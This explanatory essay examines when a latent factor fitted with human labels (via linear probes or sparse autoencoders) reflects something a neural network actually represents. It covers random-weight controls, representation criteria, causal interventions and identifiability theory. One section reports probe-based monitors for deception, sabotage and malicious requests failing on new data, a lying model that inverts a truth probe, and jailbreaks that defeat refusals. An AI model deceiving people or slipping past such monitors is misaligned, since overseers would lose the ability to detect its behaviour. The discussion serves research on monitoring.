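# When a latent factor found with human labels can be said to exist inside a neural network

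## Probes, autoencoders and the question of what a fitted factor shows

Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs, often claim that a network represents some human concept. For example, they might claim that a language model has an internal quantity that tracks whether a film review is favourable or whether a statement is true. To support such a claim, they usually collect examples that people have labelled for the concept, record the numbers that the network computes on each example, and train a small extra model to predict the labels from those numbers. Sometimes a successful extra model has found a quantity that exists inside the network. In other cases, the labels and the training have constructed the quantity from information that almost any network would provide. The accuracy of the extra model does not show which of these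 has happened.

### Activations and concept labels

A neural network transforms its input in a series of steps called layers. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Each layer then computes new lists from the ones it receives. The list a layer computes for one input is the *activation*, written h, which has thousands of entries in large models. Since a text yields one list per token, researchers commonly use the last token's list or the average of all the lists.

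Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the activation at a given layer as the embedding plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. Traces of the input words can therefore remain deep in a network even if the network has not processed their meaning.

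A *concept label* is a value a person assigns to an input to show whether, or how far, a concept applies to it. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, human annotators labeled how positive or negative each phrase is. One input can have several labels. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a grammar that generated about 380,000 sentences, each labeled for sentiment, tense, voice (active or passive) and domain (news, science and so on).

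A *latent factor* is a variable that researchers compute from the activations rather than observe directly. Latent factors usually come from probes or autoencoders.

### The linear probe

A *probe* is a classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a concept label from the activations. For a yes-or-no concept it has the form

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

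Here y is the label (1 for a positive review, 0 for a negative one), w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the sigmoid converts the total into a probability. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along it. This is why researchers speak of a "sentiment direction" or a "truth direction".

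To train the probe, researchers run the labelled texts through the network, store the activations, and adjust w and b to minimize the average of −log p(correct label | h). The network's own weights do not change. They then measure the probe's accuracy on labelled texts held back from training. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison fits in that a probe leaves the network unchanged, but a thermometer comes already calibrated, whereas a probe is calibrated with the labels and may have thousands of weights to set.

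Alain and Bengio also pointed out that no layer can contain more information about the label than the input did. The text of a review, for example, already contains the information needed to determine its sentiment. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the layer holds this information in a format from which a weighted sum can recover the label. It does not show whether training produced that format.

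### Autoencoders, sparse and supervised

An autoencoder needs no labels. It has an encoder E, which turns the activation h into a code z = E(h), and a decoder D, which turns the code back into an approximation of h. Training reduces the reconstruction loss ‖h − D(z)‖², the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) has many more units in its code than h has entries, but only a few of them may be active at once. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises the average of

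‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the units and λ sets the price of activity. A popular variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest units, setting the rest to zero. The decoder is linear, so each unit has its own direction, and the SAE rebuilds every activation as a sum of a few such directions. The hope is that each one corresponds to a single concept. People find out which concept afterwards, by looking at the texts on which the unit is most active, or by asking a language model to do so.

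A *supervised autoencoder* has an additional loss that penalises chosen units when they don't match the concept labels. The labels therefore help shape those units during training, whereas with an ordinary SAE, researchers use labels only to name or test units after training.

### Two sentiment factors with the same score

Suppose two groups each train a linear probe on a different network's activations for film reviews, and each reports a "sentiment factor" with 95% accuracy on held-out reviews. Network A learned in training to compute whether a passage is favourable. It represents the result along one direction and uses that direction when it continues the text. Network B has random weights and only converts the words of the review into a long list of scrambled numbers, which different words affect in different ways.

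There is nothing mysterious about Network B's score. Let x count how often each word of the vocabulary occurs in a review, and let the activation be h = Rx, where R is a fixed random matrix. The probe then computes

w·h = w·(Rx) = (Rᵀw)·x,

which is a weighted word count. If h has at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words, then for practically every random R, and for any list of word weights whatever, some w produces exactly that list. With fewer entries the match is approximate. Training can therefore give "superb" a positive weight and "tedious" a negative one, and if such a word list sorts 95% of reviews correctly, a probe on Network B can do so too. Network B supplied the words; the knowledge of which words are kind came from the annotators.

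Real networks come close to both cases. In *No Training Required* (2019), sentence encoders with random, untrained weights on top of ready-made word embeddings did better at sentence classification than the researchers expected. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through the layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides the closest counterpart to Network B. It trained sentiment probes on 1,000 film-review sentences, using every layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, and repeated the fit on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on all the trained layers comfortably beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, so BERT may well have learned something about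 sentiment that a test of this size could not establish.

The evidence for Network A comes from interfering with the network. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a sentiment direction and removed it from the activations while the model classified sentences from the Stanford treebank. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, obtained a direction without any positive or negative labels, from about 450 short passages grouped under nine emotion categories. Removing it lowered the accuracy of three newer models by between 5.5 and 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average. Qwen3-8B fell from 88% to 50%, which is chance level, but Llama-3-8B kept most of its accuracy and must have had other ways to classify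 the sentences.

A *revealed factor* is one whose recovery depends on what the network learned, so it disappears in suitable controls, such as repeating the fit on a copy of the network with random weights. An *imposed factor* is one that the labels and fitting procedure would have produced from almost any sufficiently rich activations. Network A's sentiment factor is revealed, while Network B's is imposed. Network B's probe does sort reviews, but the claim that Network B represents sentiment fails.

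Many cases fall between these extremes. A network may learn a factor that it does not use for its task, or retain one because the input contained it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared training tasks that did or did not require a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb. Probes recovered the property about equally well either way, so their accuracy did not show whether the task needed it. A probe's score can also depend only partly on the trained layers. The *Dead Salmons* experiments included probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. A fit to the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing the embeddings through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the randomised ones. Most of the apparent map was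 already in the embeddings, but these had also been trained, so whether to call that part "learned" depends on which weights the control randomises.

Fitting a factor without labels does not guarantee that it reflects something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to trained language models and to versions with randomised weights. In many settings, a language model could describe the SAE units from both about equally well. However, units from the randomised networks tended to respond to one token or a handful, while those from the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers. The usual summary score did not capture this difference.

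### Why the answer matters in practice

Probes need little compute and no change to the model, which makes them attractive as monitors. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments and reached over 90% accuracy on their best models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies the same method to sabotage, with a separate linear probe at each of six layers of a frozen model. Anyone who relies on such a monitor assumes that it responds to deception and will still do so in situations unlike the training examples.

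In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that flag malicious requests. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out examples from the datasets used for training, but fell sharply on other collections of harmful requests. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 99.4% to 0.4%, classifying nearly every harmful request as harmless. A simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored above 95% on most of the original datasets. The researchers then rewrote harmful requests so that only the dangerous content changed, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of the rewritten requests as malicious, because they had learned the phrasing of the training examples. These results are evidence against the probes, but they don't settle whether the networks represent harmfulness, because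 a usable direction for it could exist in these models without the training data having singled it out.

A probe can also make a factor seem absent when it is present. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) fitted a truth probe only on exchanges where the model was supposed to answer honestly. When the model lied, the probe ranked true and false almost perfectly backwards, so an observer could conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth. A probe fitted on both kinds of exchange recovered the truth without error from the same activations.

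### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when the available evidence, together with stated assumptions, fixes it up to a named set of transformations. Doubling both w and b changes none of a probe's yes-or-no answers, so those answers can at best fix the direction of w, not its length. This usually doesn't matter. The problem is more serious if the activations on the training texts all have a zero component along some direction u. Adding u to w then changes nothing on those texts, so w and w + u fit the data equally well, although they may disagree completely on new texts. Solutions that fit the evidence equally well form an *equivalence class*, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole class instead of one arbitrary member. The class can be large. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly fitted a deception probe, deleted its direction from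 the activations and fitted another, and found from 20 to nearly 100 directions that worked, depending on the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Reconstruction alone gave no reason to prefer one run's candidate factors to another's. Identifiability theory studies which further assumptions, and which kinds of label, would provide a reason.

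## Deciding what a claim of existence says

The sentence "the network has a factor for sentiment" can make at least five different claims:

1. *Sentiment is decodable.* A probe can predict it from the activations on new inputs.
2. *The factor is unique up to a stated equivalence class.* All solutions that fit the evidence agree on it, apart from harmless differences such as scale.
3. *The network uses the factor.* Changing it changes the output.
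4. *The factor carries only sentiment.* Changing it changes nothing else about the output.
5. *The factor can be wrong about sentiment.* It may indicate a favourable opinion when the reviewer hated the film.

A toy network shows how each of these can hold while the next one fails. The network reads a film review and writes a sentence to follow it. Its activation has two entries, h = (h₁, h₂). The first is the reviewer's opinion, which earlier layers have computed. The second is the number of kind words minus the number of unkind ones, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Annotators give each review a score s from −1 (hated it) to 1 (loved it).

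In straightforward reviews, the opinion and the word tally agree, so h₁ = h₂ = s. Any probe whose two weights add up to 1 then predicts every score exactly, including probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Sentiment is therefore decodable, but the labels don't determine which factor a probe should use.

Suppose we add one sarcastic review, "A masterpiece, for anyone who has trouble sleeping", with s = h₁ = −0.8 and h₂ = 0.6. The weights must then satisfy both w₁ + w₂ = 1 and −0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = −0.8, and the only solution is (1, 0). The factor is now unique up to scale (annotators who scored from −10 to 10 would have produced (10, 0)). But the network may still not use it. If the output layer depends only on h₂, the network will follow the sarcastic review with a cheerful sentence, and changing h₁ will not affect the output.

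Suppose instead that the output layer reads h₁, so the network does use the factor. Suppose also that h₁ rises with the formality of the writing. If the annotators saw only casual reviews, the labelled data can't be used to detect this dependence on formality. Raising h₁ makes the next sentence both more favourable and more formal, so the factor lacks restrictiveness, which requires that changing a factor changes only its own concept.

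Finally, a factor can carry only one thing and be unable to get it wrong. In the version whose output layer reads h₂, h₂ equals the word tally for every possible review, because the layers below it only count and rescale. If someone claims that h₂ represents the tally, then no review could make it wrong. But if the claim is that h₂ represents the reviewer's opinion, it is wrong about the sarcastic review. Whether a factor can be wrong therefore depends on what it is supposed to represent, and a probe's accuracy does not settle that.

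### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have long argued over what separates a representation from a mere correlate. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that many of them accept and turned each into a test. A network's activations on the inputs of some task represent a property Z if:

- the activations bear information about Z (*information*);
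- the network uses that information to perform the task (*use*);
- it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to misrepresent Z (*misrepresentation*).

She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, though she allows that experimenters could often treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

A successful probe is enough to establish that an activation holds information about a property. The mutual information between the property Z and the activation h is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activation minus the uncertainty that remains after. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the mutual information is at least H(Z) minus the loss. For a balanced yes-or-no label, H(Z) is 1 bit, so if a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activation holds at least 0.8 bits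 of information about the label.

Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers read the activation. Harding substitutes a set of plausible probes for those layers, for instance probes that are linear and no bigger than they need to be. An experimenter then alters the activation so that every successful probe in the set becomes less certain about Z, while probes for other properties give about the same answers. If the network's output gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information. For example, suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing its information about grammatical number should push these figures towards 50% each. If the model instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", it might do worse at the task, but this would not be evidence that it had been using the information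 about number.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. The experimenter changes the activation to shift the probes' output towards "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the original activation misrepresented the word.

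Harding has no separate criterion for uniqueness or for carrying only Z. The experiment has to address both, by considering every plausible probe and holding other properties steady. Sometimes two properties go together so closely in the training data that nobody can alter one while holding the other steady. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the activation represents.

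Information alone would be a much weaker standard. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a loose sense of "represents", common in machine learning, in which anything that depends statistically on X represents X. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Baker and colleagues point out that this sense does not allow for a representation to be wrong. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right, although their visual system holds as much information about its position as anyone's. The loose sense also allows one signal to represent many things at once. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a piece of texture, so it represents all of them.

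### Objections to misrepresentation and to tasks

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) keeps the requirements of information and use but drops the requirement of misrepresentation. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information to produce robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

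Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation a criterion for representation in order to explain a network's failures. Yetman replies that success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they misread its compass rose, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do perfectly well by staying on them. Yetman concludes that the possibility of error should not be one of the tests for whether a system has a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the criterion as redundant for its purposes.

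The map examples show that an inaccurate representation need not cause failure. They don't show that something that can't be wrong could be a map, and the highway map is in fact wrong about the side streets. The criterion seems unnecessary for claiming that BERT has a factor for parts of speech, but it is necessary for claiming that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb.

Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria attribute a representation to a network only relative to a particular task. Owning a map of Toronto explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre and also how they get between any other two points in the city. An attribution tied to one trip loses that generality. Harding fixes the task deliberately, to avoid a dispute about whether a language model's internal states have any meaning independent of human interpretation. An experiment on one dataset can also support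 only her narrower attribution, so anyone who wants Yetman's broader one needs evidence from several tasks.

### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: *association* (does A go with B?), *intervention* (does changing A change B?) and *counterfactual* (in one particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence for an answer on one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to claims about networks. Its example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless a specially written prompt (a jailbreak) gets round the refusal.

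| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
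| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused a refusal? | In this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

Association compares p(y | h) with p(y), where h is the activation and y is whether the model refuses. Intervention compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation to h′ regardless of the input. The two comparisons can give different results because an earlier layer may compute something else, such as whether the request mentions weapons, that affects both the activation and the refusal. The activation would then predict refusal even if it had no influence on it.

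To work out a counterfactual, one infers the background conditions of the actual run, makes the change, and then derives the result with those conditions kept the same. Joshi and colleagues hold that replacing an activation does only the second step. This gap looks narrower for neural networks than for medicine, since an experimenter knows the weights and can rerun the same prompt. It is less clear what else inside the network should stay fixed, and Joshi and colleagues leave open when replacing an activation counts as a genuine counterfactual.

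Harding's tests fit on this ladder. The test for information measures association, and the test for use requires intervention. The test for misrepresentation is counterfactual, because it depends on whether the output on a given input would have been better if the activation had been correct. The ladder has no separate rung for uniqueness. An experimenter can change refusals by adding a direction to the activations, but very different directions might also have worked. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusal, which is a weaker finding than that the model itself uses that direction to decide whether to refuse.

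Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They had to judge how strong a claim verbs such as "encodes" make, so the figure measures loose wording more than mistaken results.

### What it means to recover a factor

Identifiability concerns uniqueness, and an autoencoder shows why uniqueness is hard to achieve. Take an encoder E and a decoder D, and let a be any invertible function on the code. Replace the encoder with a⁻¹∘E and the decoder with D∘a. The reconstruction is unchanged, because D(a(a⁻¹(E(h)))) = D(E(h)). If one unit responded to speech and another to music, this change could turn them into two blends of speech and music without changing the reconstruction. A penalty that favours sparse codes rules out many of these alternatives, but not all.

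Joshi and colleagues conclude that identifiability results describe which structure can be recovered whatever solution one finds, but do not establish which entities exist. In a philosophical appendix, they contrast two readings of such results. On the Platonic reading, one true set of factors lies behind the data and a good method uncovers it. On the structuralist reading, which they prefer, knowledge is about relations and invariants. They cite Henri Poincaré's view that the entities in scientific theories may change from one revolution to the next while certain relations, expressed in equations, persist. Latent variables are then like coordinates, since the same figure can be described in Cartesian or polar coordinates and neither system is more correct.

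What stays the same across solutions depends on what researchers can do to the system. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. For a language model, a set of texts in which sentiment changes but topic doesn't might serve the same purpose as the magnet, as the sarcastic review did in the toy network above. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method can recover only their combination.

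A realist will object that what is in a network doesn't depend on whether anyone has tested for it. That is true, and Joshi and colleagues need not deny it, since they stay neutral about what exists beyond the recoverable structure. Their point limits a researcher to saying "given these texts and these interventions, every solution contains a factor that behaves like this", rather than "the network has a sentiment factor". A new kind of experiment may show that the factor was really two.

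### What behaviour reveals about the inside

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives an exact condition for when we can infer what a model represents from its behaviour. An example of such an inference is that a model must represent sentiment because it classifies reviews well.

A network can be split at one layer. The layers up to that point turn the input x into the activation h(x), and the rest of the network, called the head c, turns the activation into an output, so the whole predictor is f(x) = c(h(x)). Many different pairs (h, c) give the same predictor, and the set of all such pairs within a chosen class of networks is called the predictor's *fiber*. The predictor determines a property of the internal representation exactly when that property is the same for every pair in the fiber.

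If all the pairs agree, their common answer is a fact about the predictor. If two of them disagree, the predictor is compatible with both answers, so more observations of its outputs cannot rule out either one.

Disagreement is easy to produce. Take any network and any fact q(x) about its input, and define

h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c^q(u, v) = c(u).

The new activation has an extra entry that contains q(x), and the new head ignores it. For every input,

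c^q(h^q(x)) = c^q(h(x), q(x)) = c(h(x)),

so the two networks always give the same output. Let q(x) be 1 if a review mentions the film's director and 0 if it doesn't. A probe on the original activations may have been poor at detecting this. On the new ones, a probe that puts all its weight on the last entry detects it without error. A new concept has become decodable, and nothing about the network's behaviour has changed.

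Sevetlidis carried this out on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with facial attributes. Appending 39 attributes that the network was not supposed to predict raised the probe score for each to a perfect 1.000, an average gain of 0.137, without changing any prediction. The algebra guarantees this result, so the numbers only illustrate it.

Because one might object that nobody trains networks with entries that the head is built to ignore, Sevetlidis also trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images with water or land backgrounds. The classifiers were trained by five different methods, ten times each, and matched for performance. Their average accuracy ranged from 87.7% to 89.0%, while a probe for the background scored from 82.1% to 89.3%. The effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of directions over which they spread, ranged from 1.8 to 35.7. These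 classifiers don't compute the same function, so they don't test the theorem, but they suggest that ordinary training choices can change the inside of a network a good deal while leaving its accuracy about the same.

Further assumptions can make the inference from behaviour valid. Suppose the head never gives two different activations the same output. Then any change to the input that leaves the output unchanged must also leave the activation unchanged, so one can infer this invariance of the representation from the predictor's behaviour. Few heads meet this condition. For example, a head that outputs only "favourable" or "unfavourable" would meet it only if the activation had at most two possible values.

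The other remedy is to measure more than the output. Interpretability researchers usually have the activations, so they can tell h from h^q directly. But a probe is not enough, because the appended entry would pass any test of decodability even though the network doesn't use it. To find out whether the network uses an entry, a researcher has to change it and watch the output, for example with an interchange intervention, which copies in the entry's value from another input.

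### Realists, pragmatists and the choice of variables

Realists hold that some systems contain representations whether or not anyone looks for them. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes these as internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact in processes that serve some task. Selection and learning tend to produce such entities, so there is reason to expect them in trained networks. Yetman argues that language models contain them because the main alternative, a giant table of memorised answers, cannot explain how the models handle new inputs. He cites an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who showed a GPT model sixty pairs of numerical colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When the researchers reassigned the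 codes while preserving the relations between colours, so that memorised pairs would not help, the figure was 36%. With randomly scrambled pairs, it was 13%.

The best way to answer the realist is to grant that the model contained something with the structure of colour space and ask which part of the activations it was. The experiment measured only behaviour, so its results give no reason to prefer one candidate factor over another. Yetman himself regards such tests as suggestive rather than diagnostic. General evidence that networks have representations gives little support to any particular factor fitted with labels.

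Pragmatists care less about whether a factor exists than about what it can be used for. If two explanations of a network lead to the same predictions and successful interventions, pragmatists see no remaining disagreement between them. Nanda and colleagues (2025), whose position Joshi and colleagues discuss, propose judging interpretability methods by tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal, not by internal measures such as reconstruction error. There are good reasons to do this, since reconstruction error is a poor guide to what a network has learned, and a direction that reliably produces refusals is useful regardless of what it turns out to be.

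Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real one, and that this depends on what the factor responds to. The probes for malicious requests illustrate this, because they had learned the phrasing of their training examples. A pragmatist can answer that the researchers should have tested on more varied data, which seems right when one can sample the conditions of use. That answer helps less with a monitor meant to catch deception in situations that nobody can stage in advance.

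On a third view, the variables are the analyst's choice. The analyst must choose them before running a causal test, and the test cannot settle that choice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a small circuit with four binary inputs. In one description, B₁ records whether the first two inputs match, B₂ records whether the last two match, and the output records whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. In another, D₁ records whether the first two inputs match, while D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and passes it to the output. Each description translates into the other without loss, since B₁ = D₁ and B₂ records whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. But flipping B₁ flips the output, while flipping D₁ leaves the output unchanged. So whether the circuit "uses" the match between the first two inputs depends on which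 variables the analyst picked, and hence on which interventions count as basic.

Methods without labels also depend on someone's choice of which factors are interesting. The choice is built into the training objective, which may favor factors that are sparse, that are statistically independent, or that vary from one context to another.

The reply is that once the analyst has chosen the variables and how they may map onto activations, the network determines whether an intervention has the predicted effect. Geiger and colleagues accept that overly permissive mappings would allow too many claims of representation, and they look to generalisation and prediction to constrain the choice. By that standard, a factor must do more than predict the annotators' labels on new reviews. The word-count factor from the random network described earlier could predict those labels, but it gives no reason to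 expect any particular change in the network's output when someone alters it.

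## Working out what labels can pin down

To claim that a network has *the* sentiment factor, rather than one of many that fit the labels, a researcher needs evidence that determines the factor up to harmless changes such as scale. Independent component analysis (ICA), a branch of statistics, studies when observed data determine the hidden variables assumed to have generated them. A researcher who fits latent factors to a network faces the same problem, with the activations as the data.

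The standard illustration is a party where several people talk at once and several microphones record them. Every recording mixes all the voices, and the task is to recover each voice from the recordings alone. Let s = (s₁, …, sₙ) be the voices, which statisticians call *sources*, and let x be the recordings. Then

x = f(s),

where the mixing function f is unknown but invertible, and the sources are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. The problem is "nonlinear" if f may be any smooth invertible function, not only a weighted sum.

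Some ambiguity is unavoidable, because the numbering of the sources is arbitrary and, if s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are s₁³ and −s₂. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, therefore count a solution as correct if and only if each recovered coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one source, in any order.

### Why independence is not enough

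If the mixing is linear, x = As for some matrix A, independence is nearly always enough to identify the sources. The exception is Gaussian (bell-curve) sources. Two independent Gaussians with equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains the failure by counting. Variances and covariances fully describe Gaussian data with mean zero. Ten recordings have 55 of them, but the mixing matrix has 100 unknown entries. Non-Gaussian sources give the data additional structure, which is enough to identify the mixing as long as at most one source is Gaussian.

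These traces don't help with nonlinear mixing, because a nonlinear function can turn any distribution into any other. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes the conclusion of the 1999 journal version as applying to data without temporal structure.

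The Darmois construction is one way to produce wrong solutions, and it uses only ranks. It replaces x₁ with y₁, the proportion of all cases in which the first recording has a lower value. It then replaces x₂ with y₂, the proportion of cases with the same x₁ in which the second recording has a lower value. Whatever x₁ is, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of y₁.

For example, let x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. Starting from x₁, the construction correctly gives the rank of s₁ and then the rank of s₂. If we start from x₂ instead, the first coordinate is the rank of s₁ + s₂, a blend of both voices, and the second is again independent of it. Independence gives no reason to prefer one answer to the other. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call it absurd that, on this evidence, any single recording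 could count as a source. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction produces independent coordinates even if the true sources were dependent.

### Mixing every coordinate without changing the data

In machine learning, *disentanglement* means that each coordinate of a learned representation follows one underlying factor of the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this for arbitrary data without labels or further assumptions. For any two or more independent sources with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve their distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one.

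The proof constructs such a map. For example, two sources might each be uniform between 0 and 1, with values (0.9, 0.5) on a particular input.

1. Replace each source with its rank. A uniform source is its own rank, so the values stay at (0.9, 0.5).
2. Replace each rank with the value at that rank in a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. This gives (1.28, 0).
3. Rotate, for instance by turning (a, b) into (0.8a − 0.6b, 0.6a + 0.8b). This gives (1.03, 0.77).
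4. Undo the second step and then the first. This gives (0.85, 0.78).

If the first source drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and the second stays at 0.5, the same steps turn (0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.5). Both new coordinates have therefore changed, although only one source did. Yet across all inputs the new coordinates are still independent and uniform, because the rotation in the third step leaves the round Gaussian distribution unchanged.

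If a map m blends the sources s, its inverse can undo the blending, just as the autoencoder's units could be blended without changing its reconstruction. The sources m(s) with the mixing function f∘m⁻¹ therefore produce exactly the same data as s with f. A method that receives only the data has to give the same answer in both cases, so if its answer separates the sources s, it blends the sources m(s).

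Disentanglement may still work in practice, because real data may have structure that excludes most of the alternatives. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state which structure they rely on. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. Random seeds and settings such as penalty strength mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), reached the same conclusion with over 14,000 models. If reconstruction and sparsity also allow many solutions, we would expect the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds.

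### How a label exposes a rotation

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, y₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is (Var(s₁) − Var(s₂))/2 = 0, and each has variance 1. The rotated pair therefore has the same distribution as the original, so no amount of data can be used to distinguish them.

Suppose a second class of inputs, in which s₁ has variance 4, is added, and each input is labeled with its class. In the second class the covariance of y₁ and y₂ is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, while the true sources still have a covariance of zero. Requiring the sources to be independent within each class therefore rules out the rotated coordinates. For a rotation by any angle θ, the covariance is 1.5 sin 2θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation at most swaps the sources or flips their signs.

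Not every label helps, as one can see by changing what distinguishes the second class from the first:

| What differs in the second class | Covariance of y₁ and y₂ there | Rotation exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of s₁ is 4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Variance of both sources is 4 | 0 | No |
| Mean of s₁ is 3 | 0 | No |

The last row is the most worrying for interpretability. Linear probes work best when a concept shifts the mean of the activations, and here a probe could separate equally common classes with 93% accuracy. But the rotation can't be detected from the label alone. A researcher could detect it with a further assumption, for example that the sources are also independent when the two classes are pooled, which would rule out y₁ and y₂ because their pooled covariance is 1.125. Assuming that the label affects only one source would also work, but the label itself supports neither assumption.

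### How many label values the theorem needs

An *auxiliary variable*, written u, is an extra observed quantity that shifts the distribution of the sources, as the class did above. In the 2019 paper, Hyvärinen and colleagues allow it to be a class label, a time index, the earlier values of a time series or the soundtrack that goes with an image. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to noisy data and to cases with fewer sources than observed variables. The paper's method, iVAE, is a variational autoencoder, which reconstructs the data and also models the probability distribution of its code. Apart from some technical conditions, the paper's theorem has three main assumptions.

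The first is a *conditionally factorised prior*, which means that the sources are independent of each other once u is known. The distribution of each source must also have the form

p(sᵢ | u) ∝ Qᵢ(sᵢ) exp[Tᵢ₁(sᵢ)λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(sᵢ)λᵢₖ(u)].

The k functions T are called statistics, and the parameters λ determine how the label changes them. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on the label, k is 2 and the statistics are s and s². If only the variance depends on the label, k is 1 and the statistic is s².

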